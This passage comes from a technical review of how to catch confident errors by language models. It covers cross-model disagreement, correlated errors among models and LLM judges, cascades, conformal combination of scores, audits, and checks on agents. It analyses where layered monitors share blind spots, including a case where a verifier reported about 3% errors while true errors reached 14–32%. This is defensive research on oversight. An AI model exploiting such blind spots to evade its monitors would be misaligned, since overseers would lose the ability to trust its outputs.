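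Even the small gains from the 3B verifiers may not come from different knowledge. Averaging two noisy probes usually raises AUROC, so two probes on different layers of the 7B model might have produced similar gains. Tan and colleagues did not report that control. Their best evidence for diversity comes from two models of similar size, with Qwen2.5-14B checking a 12B Mistral model. AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.08 on SciQ and 0.03 on TriviaQA, although the Qwen model may also have been more capable.

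Anyone running the strongest model available has no larger verifier to use, so they can get only the part of the gain that comes from diversity.

### Disagreement between models

A system without access to activations can compare answers instead. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, from a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds the disagreement between models to the disagreement within one. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, give the formulas and detailed results for this approach. With a similarity measure that is 1 for two answers with the same meaning,

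within = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

between = total − within

Suppose a model names Chicago in every sample, one other model does the same, and three others always name Honolulu, the correct answer. If different cities have a similarity of 0, the disagreement within the first model is 0, but the total is 0.75. If all the other models also name Chicago, the total is 0 and the error goes undetected. The total can also flag a correct answer. If the first model names Honolulu and the others name wrong cities, the total is 1, the highest possible risk.

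Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks. They computed both scores from ten answers per question, using ten from one model for the disagreement within it and two from each of the five models for the total. The total had a higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), 0.14 on CoQA (questions in a conversation) and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, the AUROC for GPT-4o's answers rose from 0.59 to 0.70, and the AUROC for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

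They also looked at the 5% of answers for which the model's own samples disagreed least. Among these, the between-model term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. This is direct evidence that a second model can reveal errors that sampling agreement misses. But the comparison pools all ten tasks, so part of the difference could come from differences between the tasks. Translation, for example, has few errors and little disagreement between models, while summarization has many errors and many acceptable answers.

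The between-model term worked best on datasets where the models tend to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets). It worked worst where the models are right on different questions, because other models then often disagree with a correct answer. The method therefore suits models that get the same questions right but give different wrong answers, which is a narrower requirement than diversity.

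The gain was small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers. Shared errors could also explain it, since every model may have been trained on text containing the same popular misconceptions.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Larger comparisons suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

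This doesn't contradict the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because the two figures answer different questions. For a check based on comparing answers, the relevant quantity is

share of errors repeated = P(second model wrong, given first wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured only the last factor. If the second model is wrong on 40% of the first model's errors and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it repeats 24% of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues measured something closer to the whole product. They used open questions with many possible wrong answers and counted only errors that both models repeated in every sample.

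Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Models from different vendors can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

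Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.65. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to equally capable models from other developers. Some of this similarity could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which would attract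 even models with unrelated training. But Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

Shared training is a plausible reason for models to miss the same errors. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found less diversity among models that share more of their training before branching. They also found that disagreement within a group of models shrank as the models grew, but more slowly than the error from limited model size. They therefore expect disagreement to capture a growing share of the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

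### Judges that share errors

An LLM judge with no reference answer relies on its own knowledge, so it will tend to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, especially those from the same company as the grading model. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

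More recent judges show strong correlations as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

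effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Pairs of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better.

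Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the correlation between accurate judges. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge errs independently on 4% of pairs. Each judge would appear right 92% of the time, and the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they used a panel of weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

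Two other studies found similar dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to use more effort. The paper lists shared training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes.

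### Independent judges on factual questions

Chauhan's tests show where a judge from another company helps. The table gives the AUROC for the model judging its own answers, the best of three other judges, and the best score based on the model's own samples or token probabilities.

| Answering model and dataset | Judges itself | Best other judge | Best sampling or probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
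| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, HaluEval | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, PopQA | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HaluEval | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PopQA | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

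In eight of the nine cases, the best of three other models is a better judge than the answering model, though picking the best of three favours the other models. The best other judge also beats every score from the answering model itself when that model is Llama, the smallest, but never when it is GPT-4o or Gemini. As with the probes, much of the benefit seems to come from having a stronger model check a weaker one.

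One result suggests that using a different model as the judge helps. On PopQA, Llama's ratings of GPT-4o's answers had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o's own ratings, even though Llama has learned fewer of the facts. But the rating scale may explain some of this gap, because a judge that gives most answers the same rating gets a low AUROC from the ties.

These figures cover all errors, but a judge can do much worse on errors the model makes confidently. In the earlier breakdown for Llama on TriviaQA, GPT-4o flagged only 11% of the errors that both sampling agreement and P(True) missed.

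SelfAware's unanswerable questions have no correct answer for a second model to recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only judge that wasn't also an answering model, was close to chance on all three models' responses, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.53. No weighting of the scores in an ensemble raised the AUROC above 0.61. Since this test measures how well a score detects refusals, a judge might do better if the prompt asked whether the question has an answer, but Chauhan did not try this.

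### Why a majority vote can lose to one model

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, asked six open models to find errors in 800 responses from real conversations. The best single model had an F1 score of 63.9. Majority votes among three or five models scored between 58.9 and 62.7. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models make correlated errors. But the votes gave weaker models, including one that scored 51.6 on its own, the same weight as the best one, which could lower the result even if the models' errors were independent.

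*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives clearer evidence of shared errors. In its test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The best of the 15 models was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%, so some other model had the right answer for at least 83% of the best model's errors. A system that withholds the best model's answer whenever any of the other 14 disagrees would catch all of those errors. It would also withhold the best model's correct answer to any question that another model got wrong, and those could be a large share of its correct answers. Disagreement could therefore still serve as a warning, even though the majority vote failed to correct the best model. Whether that warning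 is useful depends on the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated from the published accuracies.

### Checking against outside evidence

Retrieval brings in information that both models may lack. A system searches for relevant documents, then a model decides whether they support or contradict the answer. For "Obama was born in Chicago", a biography that gives Honolulu as his birthplace would be enough to flag the error, even if every model had the same misconception.

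Such a check can fail because the search finds nothing relevant, the document is wrong, or the model misreads it. Suppose the search finds a relevant passage for 80% of confident errors, 90% of those passages are accurate, and the model notices the contradiction for 90% of the accurate ones. The check would then catch about 65% of the confident errors.

These failures may not be independent of the model's own errors. One self-consistent error that Tan and colleagues examined was answering "aluminum" when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, which is magnesium. They found blogs and informal articles that make the same mistake. If the model learned the error from pages like these, a web search could return the same pages as evidence for it. A reference work chosen for its accuracy would be a more independent source.

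*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends outside evidence for catching errors that models share, and Chauhan recommends it for questions outside a model's knowledge. Neither measures how well outside evidence detects confident errors. Tong and colleagues report results for methods that use outside evidence, but they don't separate confident errors from other errors.

The missing comparison would use answers on which all of a model's samples agree, including both right and wrong ones. It would check each answer with a probe on the same model, a second model working from memory, and that second model with retrieved documents. If all three checks wrongly flagged the same share of correct answers, comparing the last two would show how many more confident errors the second model catches with documents than from memory.

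## What correlated misses mean for layered oversight

Layered oversight here means using several checks together to decide whether a system releases an answer, withholds it or sends it to a person. The idea comes from safety engineering. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, which depends on surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable normal operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the layers protecting an AI system fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through is the product of their miss rates.

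Shared misses weaken layered oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports a test on 224 programming problems in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

### Three arrangements

The harm from shared misses depends on how the system uses the checks. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A check that takes little compute, such as token probability, flags 160 of the wrong answers and 80 of the 800 correct ones. It misses the other 40 wrong answers, which are confident errors by that signal. A check that takes more compute, such as a second model that looks up documents, flags 75% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, whether or not the first check flagged them.

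| Arrangement | Answers that get the costly check | Wrong answers released | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Flag if either check fires | 760 | 10 | 152 |
| Trained combiner, limited to 80 false alarms | 1,000 | 40 | 80 |
| Cheap check selects answers for the costly one | 240 | 80 | 8 |

If either flag is enough to withhold an answer, the check that takes more compute only has to examine the 760 answers that the other check passes. It catches 30 of the 40 confident errors, but the system withholds almost twice as many correct answers.

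A trained combiner uses the results of both checks to estimate the chance that each answer is wrong. In this example, that chance is 94% if both checks flag the answer, 36% if only the cheap one does, 29% if only the costly one does and 1.5% if neither does. With a limit of 80 false alarms, the combiner withholds the first two groups and releases the other two. It therefore makes the same decisions as the cheap check alone, and releases the 30 confident errors that the costly check caught. Scores on a continuous scale would allow finer distinctions, but a combiner trained on all errors can still release the rare confident ones in order to catch more of the others.

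In experiments by Chauhan and colleagues, combining scores from repeated samples helped more than combining several token-probability scores from a single answer, which brought little benefit.

The third arrangement is a cascade, in which only answers flagged as doubtful by the first check go to a second, more intensive one. The system releases the other 760 immediately, including all 40 confident errors. The second check then passes another 40 wrong answers, for a total of 80. Even a perfect second check would leave the first 40, so the first signal's risk floor limits the whole system.

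### The evidence on cascades

People use cascades mainly to save money. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work, in which a small model passed its less confident decisions to a large one. With Claude models, this cut cost by 76% and median delay by 61%, with no detectable loss of agreement with human graders. With Gemini models, agreement fell by a small but statistically significant amount, because the small model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

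Cascades improve accuracy less. A cascade can beat its second judge only on cases that the first judge decides itself and gets right but the second would get wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found few such cases when Jev, a fast commercial grading model, came first. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of nine test sets and gained at most 1.5 percentage points on the others. It could still match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost on seven of the nine.

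In the same tests, the LLM judges repeated 80% to 93% of the errors among Jev's most confident verdicts, depending on the test set. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected range would have been 34% to 64%. A cascade never sends these verdicts to the second judge, and sending them would correct few of the errors.

Some pairs of models share fewer errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 made only 15 of Jev's 75 errors on a benchmark for judges. GPT-6 could therefore correct up to 60 of Jev's errors, provided Jev's confidence in those cases is low enough that they are passed to GPT-6.

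Reported gains also depend on which data researchers use to set the threshold. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a cascade that checked 495 claims against documents had a balanced accuracy of 75.8% when the threshold was tuned on those same claims, and 74.1% when it was tuned on other claims. The stronger model alone scored 73.8%, so most of the apparent gain came from tuning on the test data.

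### The cost in false alarms

Flagging an answer if any check fires avoids the cascade's blind spot, but each added check also flags some correct answers. If three independent checks each flag 10% of correct answers, a correct answer passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so together they flag the other 27.1%. If the checks are dependent, that share can range from 10%, when they all flag the same correct answers, to 30%, when no two flag the same one.

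To bring the total false alarm rate back to 10%, an operator has to loosen each check's threshold until it flags only about 3.45% of correct answers. Each check then misses more errors. For example, same-dataset probes have an average AUROC of 0.81 on self-consistent errors. Under the assumptions used for the earlier estimates, a check with that AUROC catches 48% of errors at a false alarm rate of 10%, but only 28% at 3.45%.

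If the three checks miss errors independently, they catch 63% of them together, which is a gain. If they all miss the same errors, they catch only 28%, and the operator would have done better with one check at its original threshold. The second case can occur when checks share misses but raise false alarms on different correct answers, as signals A and B did in the earlier example.

A stronger verifier misses fewer errors but can still reject correct answers. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had other models judge a small Qwen model's solutions to hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of them, but it rejected 46% of all solutions when 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a good verifier cancels the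 savings from using a cheap model. Most of that expense comes from the small model's errors, though, since a perfect verifier would still have rejected 39% of the solutions.

### Combining dependent scores

The 3.45% figure assumes that false alarms are independent. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine scores without that assumption. They collect a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly and compute every risk score on them. For a new question, each score gives a conformal p-value:

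p = (1 + number of calibration questions with a risk score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions)

A small p-value means that few correctly answered questions look as risky. With K scores and a permitted false alarm rate of α, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the question if, for any rank j,

j-th smallest p-value ≤ α · j / (K · H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

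(Li and colleagues also divide the threshold by a factor above 1 to allow for the limited size of the calibration set.) For three scores and α = 10%, H is 1.83 and the thresholds are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.055. Suppose the p-values are 0.034, 0.036 and 0.20. The smallest is above 0.018, but the second smallest is below its threshold of about 0.0364, so the method flags the question. Two moderately suspicious scores can therefore be enough to flag a question.

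The factor H makes the method safe for dependent scores. The proof divides the range from 0 to β = α/H into K equal bands, numbered from the lowest. For a correctly answered question, each p-value falls in any given band with probability at most about β/K. A p-value in band j earns 1/j points, and one above β earns none. If the method flags the question at rank j, at least j p-values lie in the first j bands and each earns at least 1/j points, so the total is at least 1. The expected total is at most K · (β/K) · H = α, so the chance of a false alarm can't exceed α. This holds however the scores depend on each other, because the argument only adds up averages.

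The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the method can meet it and still miss errors. If all samples name Chicago, semantic entropy is 0. Every calibration question has an entropy of at least 0, so the p-value is 1. The scores that Li and colleagues tested all measure variation among 20 sampled answers, so an error repeated in nearly the same words in every sample would get p-values close to 1 on all of them, and the method would not flag it.

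The guarantee also doesn't cover every correct answer. In most of the tests, a question counts as correctly answered only if at least 18 of the 20 samples match the reference answer by word overlap. If only 12 match, the question counts as a hallucination, and flagging it counts as a success. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the method flagged 72% to 90% of the questions counted as hallucinations, depending on the model and dataset. That was up to 5.6 percentage points more than the best single score, but the results don't show how many self-consistent errors the method caught.

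An operator could add a probe, since the method accepts any score. But if the other two p-values are near 1, the probe's p-value must be below the strictest threshold, 0.018. Under the same assumptions as before, a probe with an AUROC of 0.81 then catches only 20% of self-consistent errors, compared with 48% when used alone at a 10% false alarm rate.

A simpler rule may suit confident errors better. The operator can let the probe flag 8% of correct answers and let each of the other two scores flag 1%. Together they flag at most 10% of correct answers, however the checks are correlated, because the chance that at least one fires can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The probe would then catch about 44% of self-consistent errors, but the other two scores would catch fewer guesses.

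### Reporting joint misses and auditing released answers

A check's overall miss rate doesn't show how many errors it catches that other checks miss. Suppose the second check in the first example still caught 150 of the 200 wrong answers, but none of the 40 confident errors. Its miss rate would still be 25%, but a system that flags an answer when either check does would release 40 errors instead of 10. The second check would add only false alarms. Developers should report the joint miss rate on confident errors, at the thresholds they will use, alongside the false alarm rate.

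These numbers can go out of date once the system is in use, and the checks can't detect the change. Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to school mathematics problems, then repeatedly fine-tuned the Qwen model on corrections to the rejected answers. The fine-tuning made the model worse. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout when judged by GPT-4o mini, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the reference answers. This was a single training run, so another could go differently, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

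A better answering model doesn't remove the need for outside measurement either. GPT-4o mini, used as the verifier, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues suggest that stronger models make subtler errors. The larger model also makes fewer errors in total, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that users receive more wrong answers.

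An operator can estimate how many errors remain by having people check a random sample of the answers that no signal flagged, using outside sources rather than another model's judgment. If 20 of 400 are wrong, the estimated error rate among these answers is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7.5%. If none of 300 are wrong, the rate is probably below 1%.

Audits are less effective for correcting errors. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, a verifier with a large blind spot left 25% of delivered answers wrong. Auditing 40% of items at random and adding the blind-spot cases to the training data reduced this only to 22%, because most audits covered answers that the verifier already judged well. Four verifiers with independent blind spots reduced it to 14%, but required four times as much verification. Rajput and colleagues suggest that auditing the answers on which the verifier is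 least certain might work better. That could find errors to train on, but it would tend to skip errors on which the verifier is confident, so an audit meant to measure those errors has to include a random sample.

### Where to add the next check

Questions that have no answer are best caught before the model responds, since none of the scores or combinations that Chauhan tested worked well on the responses. A check at that stage can test whether the question has an answer, and the system can refuse if it doesn't. Mistaken refusals count towards the same limit on false alarms.

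The right response also depends on why the model can't answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or handing the question to someone else. A system can't choose among these responses from a single risk score. They cite evidence that small probes can distinguish inherently unanswerable questions from ones a larger model could answer, which suggests this kind of sorting is feasible.

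For answerable questions, a check with a different source of error is usually a better use of money than another reading of the same model. In the earlier example where 20% of errors were hard to catch, a third run of the same check reduced joint misses only from 17% to 14.7%. A different check that caught half of the remaining errors would reduce them to 8.5%. If both options flag the same share of correct answers, the different check catches many more errors without raising more false alarms.

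A second language model is only a partly independent check, because it repeats some of the first model's confident errors. Comparing the answer with a reliable reference work is a more independent check, and so is running tests when the answer is code.

### Agents

An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching or editing files, and uses the result of each to choose the next. An early error can therefore affect everything that follows. In an example from Lin and colleagues, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, so all steps succeed in about 90% of 10-step runs and 61% of 50-step runs.

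False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a limit on the false-alarm rate per step gives only a weak limit for the whole run. A check that flags 1% of correct steps would interrupt about 39% of flawless 50-step runs if its false alarms were independent. If they were not independent, it could interrupt up to 50%, the sum of the 1% rates over all 50 steps.

Lin and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task such as finding and moving an object. They counted a step as an error if it increased the number of actions an expert planner would still need. The agents stated their confidence in each action.

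| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of the first error in the run | 35% | 20% |
| Average confidence stated at that step | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Runs that later recovered the lost ground | 60% | 63% |
| Runs that still completed the task | 10% | 8% |

All rows cover only runs with at least one error. A threshold on stated confidence would have done little to stop these errors. The published figures imply that Llama's average confidence over all steps was also around 0.84, so it was no less confident when it made its first mistake. Most agents got back to where they had been before the error, but few went on to finish the task. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used repairing the damage, though harder tasks could also produce both more errors and more failures.

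Waiting for more evidence doesn't solve the problem. The agents also estimated at each step whether the whole task would succeed. Over the last ten steps, these estimates exceeded the actual success rate by 42 percentage points for Qwen and 83 for Llama. Their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.29, compared with about 0.76 for a score based only on the number of steps so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on much shorter question-answering runs, was also overconfident at every step, but its estimates predicted success better than the step count.

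Lin and colleagues warn that adding agents built on the same model doesn't necessarily help either. A reviewing agent that also shares the first agent's history could accept a false premise from an early step and approve every later action that follows from it.

The value of a check also depends on whether the action can be undone. Opening the wrong file does little harm, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be recalled. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that a system should intervene when the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the downside of intervening, so one step may need intervention while another with the same risk of failure does not. For confident errors, this favours placing an outside check before every irreversible action, whatever confidence the agent states, because a cascade that sends only doubtful actions for review would let the most confident mistakes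 through where they do the most damage.
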